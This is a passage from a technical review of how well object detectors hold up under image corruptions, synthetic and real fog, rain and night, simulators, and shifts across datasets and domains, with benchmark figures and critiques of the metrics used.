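mPC = (1/15) × sum over c of [(1/5) × sum over s of P_(c,s)]

rPC = mPC / P_clean

Faster R-CNN lost a large part of its score on every dataset.

| Dataset | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
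|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes has many small objects, while the PASCAL VOC images are fairly simple. P is also measured differently across the datasets. It is AP at an IoU of 0.5 for PASCAL VOC, but for COCO and Cityscapes it is the COCO version of AP, which also penalises loose boxes. This difference therefore can't explain the gap between COCO and Cityscapes.

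The ratio rPC depends on the clean score as well as on the number of points lost to corruption. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a much larger backbone (the part of the network that turns the image into features), its COCO score rose from 36.3 to 41.3 on clean images and from 18.2 to 23.4 on corrupted ones. Corruption lowered the score by about 18 points with either backbone, but rPC rose from 50.2 to 56.6 percent.

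A more extreme case comes from their attempt at a remedy. They used a style-transfer program to repaint training images with the textures of randomly chosen paintings, so that the detector would rely less on texture. A detector trained only on repainted COCO images had an rPC of 65.6 percent, compared with 50.2 for the standard detector. But it scored lower on corrupted images, 14.1 against 18.2, and its rPC was higher only because its clean score had dropped to 21.5. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC, so a drop in the clean score does not improve a detector's rank.

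Training on the original and repainted images together worked better. On Cityscapes it raised mPC from 12.2 to 17.2 and left the clean score almost unchanged, at 36.3. On COCO the gain was smaller, from 18.2 to 20.4, and the clean score fell by 1.7 points.

On PASCAL VOC, Michaelis and colleagues found that the detector tended to keep more of its score under corruptions that changed the pixels more on average, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.45). Fog and brightness shift the whole image but leave its edges in place, whereas impulse noise changes only a few pixels and does drastic damage. With 15 corruptions, the correlation could be chance, but it still gives no support for using pixel change as a proxy for difficulty.

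### Fog from a formula

The fog among the 15 corruptions takes no account of distance, but real fog hides far objects more than near ones. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to Cityscapes with the standard optical model for daytime fog:

I = J t + L(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness of a point in the clear image, and I is its brightness in fog. L is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance to the point in metres, and β sets how thick the fog is. The fraction of the point's light that reaches the camera is t, and the rest of I is light scattered by the fog.

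Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, or 2.996/β. If β is 0.02 per metre, visibility is about 150 metres. At 50 metres, t = exp(−1) = 0.37, so 37 percent of an object's light reaches the camera. The contrast between two things at the same distance is also multiplied by t. If a coat and the wall behind it differ by 40 of the 255 grey levels in the clear image, they differ by 15 levels at 50 metres and by less than one at 200 metres.

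Michaelis and colleagues ran their Cityscapes detector on three versions of the resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes.

| β (per metre) | Visibility | Light arriving from 50 m | AP | Share of clean AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | clear | 100% | 36.4 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | 30.2 | 83.0% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 25.1 | 69.0% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 18.7 | 51.4% |

These fog levels have a physical meaning, which most corruption severities lack. A developer could limit the operational design domain to a visibility of at least 300 metres and test at that limit. But the scores cover objects at all distances, so the halved AP doesn't imply that the detector would miss half the people in front of a slow car. Even in the thickest of these fogs, 64 percent of the light arrives from an object 22 metres away, roughly the distance that Feifel and colleagues assumed for braking from 30 km/h.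 Recall by distance would show how many people the detector misses at short range, and it could be computed from the same images and labels.

The formula needs the distance to every pixel, and errors in those distances cause most of the visible flaws. Cityscapes has images from two side-by-side cameras, and software estimates distance from the offset between them, but the estimates have large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues filled the holes by cutting the image into about 2,000 patches, fitting a plane to each patch with enough good data, and using those planes to fill nearby patches of similar colour. According to *SynFog* (2024), Foggy Cityscapes still has holes and sudden jumps in the fog. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) presents a later version, Foggy Cityscapes-DBF, which uses the outlines of labelled objects to keep a sharper edge between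 near and far objects. False edges in the fog could cause a detector to fail for a reason that would not arise on a road.

Sunlight is also a problem, because most Cityscapes scenes have a clear sky and fog added over sharp shadows doesn't look much like fog. For a high-quality version of their foggy images, Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only overcast scenes in which the software had also taken the fog's brightness from a patch of real sky. Of the 3,475 finely labelled images, 550 passed, including just 52 of the 500 validation images. Michaelis and colleagues report the same clean AP for their detector in the fog test as on ordinary Cityscapes, 36.4, so they apparently used all 500 validation images. If so, about nine in ten of their foggy images came from scenes that Sakaridis and colleagues had excluded from the high-quality version.

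Even so, the modelled fog has something in common with real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues took a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, and trained it further on 498 of the foggy images. Its score (mean IoU) on 101 photographs of real foggy roads rose from 34.9 to 37.8. The gain is modest, but there would be no reason to expect one if the network had learned only the quirks of the software.

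### Real rain, snow and night

Michaelis and colleagues also tested on real weather images from BDD100K. They trained Faster R-CNN on images tagged "clear" and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy weather. AP was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow, so the detector kept 99.3 percent of its clear-weather score in rain and 84.9 percent in snow. A second detector, trained on daytime images, scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night, keeping 71.7 percent.

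These losses are smaller than the 51.4 percent for modelled fog, but the data don't show that altered images exaggerate the danger. Michaelis and colleagues caution that many images tagged "rainy" show only wet roads, not falling rain. They also never compared modelled fog with real fog, because the validation set had 13 foggy images, too few to use.

More recent results on real images are much worse. When Mahin and colleagues tested their five detectors on all of ACDC, which covers real fog, rain, snow and darkness, mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell by as much as 62.9 percent at night. DETR, the weakest of the five by this measure, kept an average of 69 percent of its clear-day score over the four conditions. Part of that loss may come from differences in streets and camera. Michaelis and colleagues reduced this problem by staying within one dataset, but they could then test only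 the weather its drivers had recorded.

### Can altered images stand in for real ones?

Detectors have improved a great deal since 2019 but still lose accuracy on corrupted images. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), three recent YOLO models and the transformer-based RT-DETR all declined steadily as severity rose. The largest survey is DetecBench, introduced in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 61 detectors and 25 corruptions. It summarises each detector by its worst score on any corruption at severity 3, so a total failure on one corruption brings the summary score close to zero. Depth-aware versions of motion blur and fog caused such failures in many detectors.

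Detectors that did well on clean images also tended to have better worst-case scores, and those with transformer backbones had an advantage. Average scores on the depth-aware corruptions and the older flat ones were closely correlated, so *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* says developers who only want to compare detectors can skip the resource-intensive depth-aware set. That advice is risky for a car, because the depth-aware set contained the corruptions that caused the near-total failures.

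The same paper concludes that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy for real conditions. DetecBench contains no real weather, so the evidence comes from segmentation models. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, scored each on the 15 corruptions at severity 3 and on the real images of ACDC, and computed the correlation between the two sets of scores across models.

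| Altered images | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues infer from the first row that "we do not need to go into the wild" to collect such images, but this is hard to accept given the other rows. A correlation of 0.349 means that scores in artificial fog account for only about 12 percent of the variation between models in real fog. The frost corruption, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the image, predicts performance in real fog better than the fog corruption does, which is odd if the corruptions work by imitating the weather.

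A likelier explanation is that some models do better than others on almost any image. Two tests can then agree closely even if neither has much to do with the other's conditions. To show that corrupted images add information, researchers would have to compare models with equal clean scores and check whether the corruption test still predicts which of them does better in real weather. The published correlations don't separate that predictive value from general model quality. They also concern the order of the models, so even a perfect correlation would be compatible with real losses half or twice as large as the artificial ones.

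*Failure or Drift?* (2026), a study of systems that track a camera's own position, concludes more cautiously from the same segmentation results that good agreement on average can hide a mismatch for a particular corruption. A perception component has to work in particular conditions, so average agreement is of limited use to its developers.

### What a severity level measures

An average over 75 combinations gives each the same weight, even though a severity of 3 means different things for different corruptions. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level changes COCO images. Their three metrics included the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares pixels, and LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look.

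The levels are uneven and sometimes out of order. For the elastic transform, which warps the image, level 3 is the mildest of the five on all three measures, and this is the level at which DetecBench tests. The measures also rank the corruptions differently. The mildest fog changes an image more than the strongest defocus blur by PSNR, but the blur is more than twice as strong as the fog by LPIPS. There is no single scale for comparing the corruptions, and Becker and colleagues don't propose one. They recommend publishing the measured strengths beside the original levels.

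Becker and colleagues classify each image degradation by how it looks and by whether it arises in the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's image processing, or transmission. The source matters because faults that look similar can have different remedies. Motion blur depends on exposure time and how fast things move, while defocus depends on the lens and distance, so a detector that copes with one may fail on the other. They tested the detector YOLOv10-m on 59 degradations classified this way, and faults modelled on real cameras and their electronics caused abrupt failures that the usual corruptions did not.

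Some newer benchmarks tie severity to real conditions instead. *AegisBench* (2026), which covers finding people from the air after disasters, uses statistically calibrated corruptions specific to each kind of disaster. For crowd counting, *CrowdCC* (2026) compares artificial rain and snow with photographs of real weather and requires each severity level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images on selected statistics. This rules out implausibly heavy snow but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't show that models would rank in the same order in real snow.

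### Changing the background

Zlotnikov and colleagues, whose transplanted objects appeared in the previous section, also showed objects against plain backgrounds and moved, turned or resized them within their original scenes. They built 131,885 test images from 4,952 COCO photographs. Their benchmark is more useful here than most because it reports the change in misses for five detectors at a fixed threshold.

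Plain backgrounds increased misses the least. The five detectors missed 13 percent more objects on average against a solid colour, and 32 percent more against a blurry random pattern. Against photographs of other places, the increase ranged from 90 percent to 227 percent, the highest figure being for Faster R-CNN. A real scene evidently misleads a detector more than a plain background does, although the two tests used different selections of images. Turning an object raised misses by 94 percent on average, and shrinking it by 106 percent. The shrinking result is weak evidence about the effect of context, because small objects are harder to detect anywhere.

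False alarms fell by 33 to 61 percent on the photographic backgrounds, so the detectors were making fewer detections overall. The fall was partly because Zlotnikov and colleagues chose backgrounds without any detectable objects, which left fewer things to mistake for something else.

Pasting could cause some of the misses, since a detector might react to the seam around the object, but two results suggest that it isn't the main cause. The share of objects with any adequate box fell by 22.5 percent on the least typical backgrounds but by only 3.6 percent on moderately typical ones, though both involve the same pasting. The unaltered photographs described earlier showed a similar pattern. Surprisingly, the share fell by 9.9 percent on the most typical backgrounds, more than on the moderately typical ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn quite specific associations, such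 as how a boat on a lake looks, and that a pasted boat with the wrong lighting or scale doesn't match them.

They also retrained a YOLO model after adding about 11,000 altered images to its training data. Misses on ordinary photographs fell by 9 to 21 percent, depending on the alteration. The model also drew 22 to 36 percent more boxes, so some of the recall recovered at a fixed threshold may simply come from the extra boxes. AP rose by only 1 to 3 percent.

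The benchmark also adds to the evidence that AP can fail to reflect misses. The detectors lost almost the same share of their mean average precision, between 49.6 and 50.8 percent, on COCO-O, a set of real images in unfamiliar styles discussed in the next section. But their misses on the altered images rose by between 24 and 72 percent, depending on the detector.

### Simulators and generated weather

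A simulator draws the whole scene, so it can vary weather and time of day smoothly and label every frame automatically. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) used CARLA, an open driving simulator, to produce 2.5 million labelled frames in eight locations, with varying cloud, rain, fog, time of day, and density of traffic and pedestrians. In most sequences the conditions stay fixed, but in 600 they change gradually, for instance from day to night and back. A developer can use such a sequence to look for the point where recall drops below an acceptable level, whereas comparing "day" with "night" would show recall only at the two ends.

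Faster R-CNN, trained on clear simulated days, had a mean average precision of 46.9 on clear days, 41.3 in rain, 37.3 at dawn and dusk, 21.0 in fog and 15.4 at night. It kept 88 percent of its clear-day score in rain, 45 percent in fog and 33 percent at night. These comparisons are not strictly paired, because each sequence starts from a random arrangement of traffic. SHIFT relies on spreading the conditions evenly over many sequences to keep the mix of objects similar. A simulator could restore the pairing by replaying one scene in every kind of weather.

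To check the simulation, Sun and colleagues trained three detectors on clear days in BDD100K and compared the pattern of performance losses with that in simulation. They report a similar trend and the same ranking of detectors. Three detectors can be ranked in only six ways, so a matching ranking is weak evidence by itself.

The sizes of the losses match less well. The 33 percent kept on simulated nights is less than half of the 71.7 percent that Michaelis and colleagues measured on real nights in BDD100K, but close to the worst result that Mahin and colleagues found on ACDC, where one detector kept 37 percent of its score. Night scenes range from a lit high street to an unlit lane, and a simulator's night is only one of many possible versions. Calibration differed even more. For a segmentation model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in fog was 48.8 points in SHIFT but 9.7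 in BDD100K, although BDD100K has few foggy images.

Simulation also allows tests that would be too dangerous on a road, such as a child running out in front of a car. The pedestrian braking system SMIRK exists only in a simulator, partly for this reason.

Generative models can change the weather in real driving video. *RealWeather* (2026) describes a system that learns weather from real footage and can add it, remove it or adjust its strength. The system also produces effects that physics-based editing often leaves out, such as spray from tyres. The paper compares its output side by side with that of earlier tools, including AutoAWG and Cosmos-Transfer, on how realistic the weather looks and how faithfully the original scene is preserved.

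Altered images should be judged by their effect on detectors rather than by how real they look to people. A detector may depend on fine texture that no viewer would notice. Conversely, the snow corruption in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues looks quite unlike real snow, yet it predicted the ranking of models in real snow very well. A more relevant check than visual realism would be to film a street in both sunshine and rain, generate rain from the sunny version, and see whether a detector misses the same kinds of object in both rainy versions. The labels on generated video also need checking, because a model that redraws the image could erase a distant pedestrian or add one.

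### Labels on people nobody can see

A paired test reuses the clear image's labels for the altered image. This saves a great deal of work, but a label becomes wrong when the alteration hides its object completely. The thickest version of Foggy Cityscapes has β = 0.06, which gives a visibility of 50 metres. For a pedestrian 100 metres away, t is exp(−6), or 0.0025. The coat and the wall that differed by 40 grey levels now differ by a tenth of a level, which an ordinary image file can't store. The pedestrian is no longer in the image but is still labelled, so the evaluation counts a miss that no detector could have avoided.

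Suppose an altered test set has 200 labelled pedestrians, of whom fog has erased 40, and the detector finds 120. Recall is 120/200 = 0.60 with all the labels and 120/160 = 0.75 with only the visible people. The 0.75 figure describes the detector and shows how much training could improve it. The 0.60 figure is closer to what a car faces, because the 40 people are still standing in the fog, and if the camera can't record them, the car needs radar or must slow down. Readers are misled only when a study reports one figure and they take it for the other.

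Labels on real foggy images usually err in the opposite direction, by leaving out the faintest people. The same detector in the same fog would therefore probably show lower recall on altered images than on real ones, purely because of the labels. Sakaridis and colleagues left the 68 coarsely labelled images among their own photographs of real fog out of their detection tests, because a good detector could lose precision by finding people the annotators had skipped.

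Some alterations move an object but leave it visible. Becker and colleagues warn that the elastic transform warps the image while the annotated boxes stay where they were. For a pedestrian 12 pixels wide, a five-pixel shift is enough to turn a correct detection into a miss. The elastic transform is one of the 15 corruptions in the standard benchmark, so every published mPC may partly reflect this mismatch.

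A benchmark can reduce the problem by removing or marking the labels of hidden objects and reporting how many there are. *CrowdCC* reports the annotation loss for corruptions that alter the people to be counted. The loss is easy to calculate for modelled fog because t is known for every pixel, and a simulator can record exactly how much of each pedestrian remains in view.

### Ranking detectors and finding weak points

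Defenders of altered images can accept most of this. They reply that choosing between two detectors, or learning that one fails in motion blur, does not require knowing the exact loss, and that altered images make both possible with some computing time.

The evidence on whether corruption changes how detectors rank is mixed. Michaelis and colleagues compared nine detectors on COCO and found nearly the same order on corrupted images as on clean ones. Five kept their places, but two versions of Faster R-CNN with stronger backbones overtook the two Cascade models, which have a more elaborate final stage and dropped two places each. Clean scores would not have shown that the benefit of a stronger backbone persists under corruption, while a better final stage doesn't help much. The study tested only Faster R-CNN on real weather, so it is unknown whether those four detectors would also swap places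 in real snow.

The training experiment in the same study gives a more direct check, since Michaelis and colleagues tested one improvement on both altered and real images. Adding repainted images to the training data raised the score by 41 percent on corrupted Cityscapes and by 40 percent in the thickest modelled fog. On real images from BDD100K, the gain was only 1 percent in rain, 3 percent in snow and 5 percent at night. The real conditions were milder, so there was less to gain. These three gains amount to one AP point or less on fairly small test sets, and sampling error could account for some of them.

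The case for using these tests to find weak points is stronger. In DetecBench, detectors failed so badly under motion blur and depth-aware fog that no plausible error in the severity scale would explain the failures. Zlotnikov and colleagues used pasted objects to find the effect of unusual surroundings, then confirmed it in ordinary photographs, which is probably the best way to use such a test. A weak point that appears only in altered images may be an artefact of the software used to alter them. A detector that passes may also still fail in real weather, because most of these tests change one thing at a time, whereas rain can bring glare from a wet road, drops on the lens and people behind umbrellas together.

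Much of the remaining weakness is in the reporting and would be easy to fix. Michaelis and colleagues, DetecBench and SHIFT all give average precision as their main result, although every run also produces the boxes and scores needed to compute recall at a fixed threshold. For modelled fog, a developer could plot recall against visibility in metres, with separate curves for near and distant pedestrians, and count invisible pedestrians separately. If recall for near pedestrians changed little at 300 metres of visibility but fell sharply at 150, the developer would know how dense the fog should be when collecting real images.

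## Tests on real images from new conditions and places

Tests on real photographs don't depend on how accurately software simulates conditions such as fog. They do require labelled images that differ from the training data in a known way. Developers usually get these by excluding one kind of image from training, such as all images taken in snow, all those taken after dark, or all those from one city, climate zone or camera model. They can also train on one dataset and test on another. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) lists similar choices across computer vision, where researchers have varied image style, background, location and data source.

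Developers have to assign each drive or place entirely to either the training set or the test set. If they divide the frames at random, two frames of the same street taken a second apart can land in different sets, and the test then measures little more than memorization.

### Separating the weather from the street

Real test sets lack the main advantage of altered images, which is that the scene stays the same. When it snows, many cyclists stay at home, pedestrians put up their hoods, and snow covers parked cars. After dark, there are fewer children about and more people near lit shop fronts. The effect of the mix in the earlier formula is therefore no longer zero. Comparing recall in July and January measures the combined effect of the snow and the changes in people's behavior. That may be the right figure for a car that will drive in January, but it doesn't show whether more snowy training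 images would help.

Matched images remove part of this problem. ACDC uses satellite positioning to pair each image taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness with a clear-weather image from nearly the same spot. The road, buildings and camera stay the same, but the people and cars differ because the two images come from different drives, so a developer can't list the individual pedestrians that the fog hid. The comparison by Mahin and colleagues doesn't benefit from the matching, because their clear-day images came from BDD100K.

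A fog chamber allows tighter control. It is a hall, typically a few tens of metres long, where nozzles fill the air with water droplets. Researchers can film a dummy at a measured distance in clear air, add fog until the measured visibility falls to 50 metres, and film again. Because only the fog has changed, the labels from the clear recording still apply. But a hall has one background, fits only a few people, and is too short to test a pedestrian 100 metres away. It may be most useful for checking whether fog simulated with the formula causes the same misses as real fog.

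Researchers can also sort photographs by what is unusual about them. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) adds 7,983 new images to an older collection and groups them by five factors: context, pose, shape, texture and weather. It has about 229 objects for each class and factor. If the objects were independent, a recall near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so a developer could detect large effects of weather on a single class but not small ones.

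### COCO-O and effective robustness

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) created the standard test of this kind for general detectors, *COCO-O*. They searched the web for images of COCO's 80 classes in six domains: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as toys and origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. They combined search terms, as in "cartoon + dog + car", to avoid collecting only pictures of a single centred object. They tested more than 100 detectors on the resulting 6,782 images, which contain 26,624 labelled objects.

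Faster R-CNN's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 37.4 on COCO to an average of 16.4 over the six domains. Most of that loss came from domains with little relevance to driving, such as sketches, where it scored 9.8, and tattoos, where it scored 10.1. In the weather domain, which has 961 images of rain, snow and fog, it scored 25.1, about a third lower than on COCO.

The main results contain no recall figures, but *COCO-O* notes that Faster R-CNN, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, failed to locate most of the objects in a set of example pictures. Work on runtime monitors, covered in the next section, gives recall for people on the same images.

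Detectors with high COCO scores also tend to score higher on COCO-O, so a plain ranking partly rewards general quality. To allow for this, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 classic detectors. Its slope was 0.45, meaning that each extra point on COCO went with 0.45 points on COCO-O. Effective robustness is a detector's height above that line:

effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

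For Faster R-CNN, the line predicts 0.45 × 37.4 = 16.8. The detector scored 16.4, so its effective robustness is about −0.4. The table adds a version of Faster R-CNN with a newer backbone, PVTv2-B2, and Deformable DETR, a detector built on transformers. (The published values of effective robustness use unrounded averages.)

| Detector | COCO | Predicted on COCO-O | Actual on COCO-O | Effective robustness | Weather domain only |
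|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.8 | 16.4 | −0.41 | 25.1 |
| Faster R-CNN with PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 20.5 | 24.9 | +4.33 | 37.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 20.0 | 18.5 | −1.49 | 30.2 |

A detector above the line scores higher on COCO-O than expected for a classic detector with the same COCO score. It may still lose much of its score, as the PVTv2-B2 version does: it is more than four points above the line but loses 45 percent. A detector below the line may also be the better choice. Deformable DETR has lower effective robustness than the standard Faster R-CNN but scores two points higher on COCO-O.

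Averaging over six domains also hides how detectors perform in bad weather. Mao and colleagues concluded that transformer detectors are more vulnerable to natural shifts than older designs. That is true on average, but in the weather domain Deformable DETR kept 68 percent of its COCO score and the original DETR kept 71 percent, against 67 percent for Faster R-CNN. The two transformers' negative scores come from the paintings, toys, cartoons, tattoos and sketches, so they are no reason for a car maker to avoid these detectors in rain.

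The line is also less reliable for detectors that score far outside the range used to fit it. None of the detectors in the original comparison scored above 51.6 on COCO. EVA, the best detector on COCO-O in 2023, scored 64.2 on COCO and 57.8 on COCO-O, which gives it an effective robustness of almost 29. That figure assumes that classic detectors would have stayed on the same line if they had reached 64, but nobody knows whether they would have.

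Some of the improvements that Mao and colleagues tested also made the training data more like the test data. Faster R-CNN's score on COCO-O rose from 16.4 to 20.4 after training with images restyled as paintings, the method that Michaelis and colleagues had used against corruptions. One of COCO-O's six domains consists of paintings, so part of that gain may come from training on images that resemble them.

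### Other climates and other floods

Al-Emadi and colleagues questioned the practical reason for training a detector on one artistic style and testing it on another. Their benchmark, RWDS, uses satellite images and shifts that an aid agency would encounter. One part divides images from around the world into tropical, dry and temperate zones, with 16 object classes. Another covers buildings after floods in India and the United States, and a third covers buildings after four hurricanes in North America. In the flood and hurricane images, the detector must label each building as damaged or undamaged.

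In RWDS, Al-Emadi and colleagues account for the mix of objects by comparing detectors trained in a location with detectors trained elsewhere, using the same test set from that location. A hard test set lowers both scores, so it can't by itself explain the gap between them. The table shows mAP for detectors trained in the test location, then for those trained in one other location (averaged where there are several). DINO is a transformer detector, and GLIP is an open-vocabulary detector, which takes the names of the objects to find as text.

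| Test images | Faster R-CNN | DINO | GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical zone | 7.2 → 3.9 | 11.0 → 5.6 | 9.8 → 6.3 |
| Dry zone | 7.5 → 6.0 | 9.6 → 8.0 | 8.8 → 8.2 |
| Temperate zone | 7.7 → 3.4 | 11.0 → 5.6 | 9.2 → 5.4 |
| Floods in India | 4.5 → 1.3 | 7.0 → 2.2 | 6.7 → 3.3 |
| Floods in the US | 25.5 → 1.8 | 30.8 → 4.3 | 30.7 → 11.9 |
| Hurricane Florence | 34.5 → 8.6 | 36.5 → 12.0 | 40.8 → 19.0 |
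| Hurricane Harvey | 25.1 → 3.7 | 31.4 → 4.9 | 29.2 → 7.0 |

Differences in training set size still affect these results. The dry zone shows the smallest losses, but it has only 43,000 training objects, while the other two zones have about 120,000 each. Detectors from the other zones were therefore trained on almost three times as many objects as the local one, which probably hid part of the loss in performance caused by changing zones.

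Hurricane Florence provides a stronger test, because training on other hurricanes used far more data and still gave a lower score. GLIP scored 40.8 on Florence after training on about 5,300 buildings from that hurricane, but 30.7 after training on about 46,800 buildings from the other three. It averaged only 19.0 after training on a single other hurricane, so variety in the training data helped. On Harvey, going from one other hurricane to three raised its score only from 7.0 to 7.8.

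Differences in landscape explain only part of these losses. Damaged buildings make up 21 percent of the training objects for Florence and 82 percent for Hurricane Matthew, so moving between the two also changes how common each class is. If the detector boxes a building correctly but misjudges the damage, the result counts as a miss. Al-Emadi and colleagues applied TIDE, the error-sorting toolkit described earlier, to detectors trained in the tropical zone and tested in the dry one. Misclassification was the largest source of error for all three detectors. Missed objects came second for Faster R-CNN, while false alarms on the background caused more error than missed objects for GLIP and Grounding DINO, another open-vocabulary detector. A map of building locations might therefore lose less accuracy in a new place than the mAP suggests, but confirming this would require measuring recall without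 regard to class.

### Training and testing across fourteen domains

COCO-O is too small to train on, but *COUNTS* (2025) contains 222,234 real images with 35 classes in 14 domains, including snow, street, indoor, water, dim light and occlusion. In the main experiment, detectors are trained on eight domains and tested on the other six. Incomplete labels did little harm in training but made test results unreliable, so annotators redrew the boxes in about 23,000 validation and test images.

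Faster R-CNN scored 27.9 on validation images and between 10.3 (water) and 17.8 (sky) in the six new domains. The best detector, which uses the image model DINOv2, scored 38.9 on validation images and between 16.5 and 25.2 in the new domains. In dim light, the condition closest to night driving, Faster R-CNN kept 50 percent of its validation score and DETR kept 60 percent. As with the weather results from COCO-O, the evidence against transformer detectors doesn't extend to poor visibility.

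The domains of COUNTS are of different kinds. Dim light changes how an object looks, "occlusion" selects objects that are harder to see in any setting, and the sky images often show objects far from the camera. A low score under occlusion mostly reflects how hard those objects are to see, and would appear even if the training data had covered every domain.

COUNTS also tests multimodal language models, which take images and text together. The exact training data for these models is not public, so the benchmark defines domain shift as a difference between the examples in the prompt and the test image. In one task, the model chooses the name of the object inside a marked box from a list. Without examples, GPT-4o answered 65.9 percent correctly and Gemini 1.5 Flash 59.1 percent. One example from the same domain as the test image raised Gemini's accuracy to 67.0 percent, while one from a different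 domain lowered it to 35.8 percent and GPT-4o's to 55.2 percent.

This accuracy doesn't measure recall, because the model is given a box showing where to look. When the models had to draw the boxes themselves, their mAP was only 10.6 and 8.2. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger, so these scores are out of date. However, *OODBench* (2026) reports that vision-language models still do worse on unusual examples of common classes.

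### From one dataset to another

Changing the whole dataset is the harshest of these tests and the hardest to interpret, because the streets, cameras, weather and labelling rules all change together. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained the same version of Faster R-CNN separately on two general datasets, COCO and Objects365, and two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They tested each detector on all four, counting only the classes shared by the training and test datasets. The table gives mAP as a percentage.

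| Trained on | Tested on COCO | Objects365 | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.6 | 4.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Objects365 | 28.6 | 19.8 | 26.8 | 10.3 |
| Cityscapes | 1.5 | 2.0 | 40.2 | 2.5 |
| BDD100K | 1.9 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 29.8 |

(The running text of the paper reads its table the other way round and calls Cityscapes the most transferable training set. The table's headings and the abstract support the reading given here, which is also more plausible.)

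The results depend heavily on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. A detector trained on BDD100K achieved 68 percent of the score of a Cityscapes-trained detector when both were tested on Cityscapes, but a detector trained on Cityscapes achieved only 8 percent of the score of a BDD100K-trained detector on BDD100K. BDD100K has many more images and includes night, rain and snow, while Cityscapes shows mostly European streets in good daylight. A developer who tested only the transfer from BDD100K to Cityscapes would conclude that detectors transfer between driving datasets fairly well.

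Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that transfer within a type, from general to general or from driving to driving, is relatively stable. The score of 2.5 for training on Cityscapes and testing on BDD100K is hard to reconcile with that. Detectors trained on either general dataset did better on BDD100K than the one trained on Cityscapes, which suggests that variety in the training images can matter more than their subject. The comparison isn't exact, because each pair of datasets shares a different set of classes. That may also explain why a detector trained on BDD100K beat one trained on COCO when both were tested on Objects365, because the BDD100K detector was scored on only a few common classes.

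To find out how much of the loss came from differences in class names, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced each predicted class with the target dataset's closest class by word similarity. This raised mAP by only 1.2 to 3.6 points. They infer that differences between the images are the main cause of the loss in the hardest cases. But the correction changes only the class names, not the boxes, so it can't repair other differences in labelling rules, such as how cyclists and their bicycles are boxed.

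The same label can refer to different things in different datasets. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) describes detectors trained separately on two collections of diseased vine leaves, both using the labels "downy mildew" and "powdery mildew". Each detector failed almost completely on the other collection but worked on its own, so faulty training can't explain the failure. The paper suggests that the two collections pose different visual problems under the same names.

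### Open-vocabulary detectors

Open-vocabulary detectors learn from very large collections of images and text, so one might expect them to cope better with unfamiliar scenes. An early comparison of three such detectors on COCO-O and on corrupted COCO images seemed to confirm this (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating Robustness of Open-Vocabulary Foundation Object Detectors under Distribution Shifts*).

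| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness | Weather domain only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 26.4 | 16.0 | 4.09 | 19.5 |
| YOLO-World | 39.3 | 23.4 | 5.73 | 37.9 |
| Grounding DINO | 48.4 | 41.5 | 19.74 | 33.7 |

The figures that make Grounding DINO look far more robust than the others are not directly comparable. Chhipa and colleagues took its COCO score of 48.4 from another paper and measured the rest themselves. Under the mildest brightness change, their Grounding DINO scored only 26.1, while YOLO-World scored 33.5. A slight brightening is very unlikely to have caused a 22-point drop, so Grounding DINO's clean score in their set-up was probably well below 48.4.

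The prompts also made the task easier than it would be in deployment. For each image, the detector received only the names of the classes that the image contained. Given a tattoo of a dog and the word "dog", it has to find the shape but doesn't have to choose among 80 classes. A detector in a car has to work without being told whether the next frame contains a cyclist.

Comparing the same detector at two levels of corruption removes the need for the borrowed score. From the mildest fog to the thickest, Grounding DINO kept 92 percent of its mAP, OWL-ViT 74 percent and YOLO-World 66 percent, so Grounding DINO seems to degrade more slowly. But YOLO-World scored higher than Grounding DINO on the real weather images, even though its effective robustness was 14 points lower.

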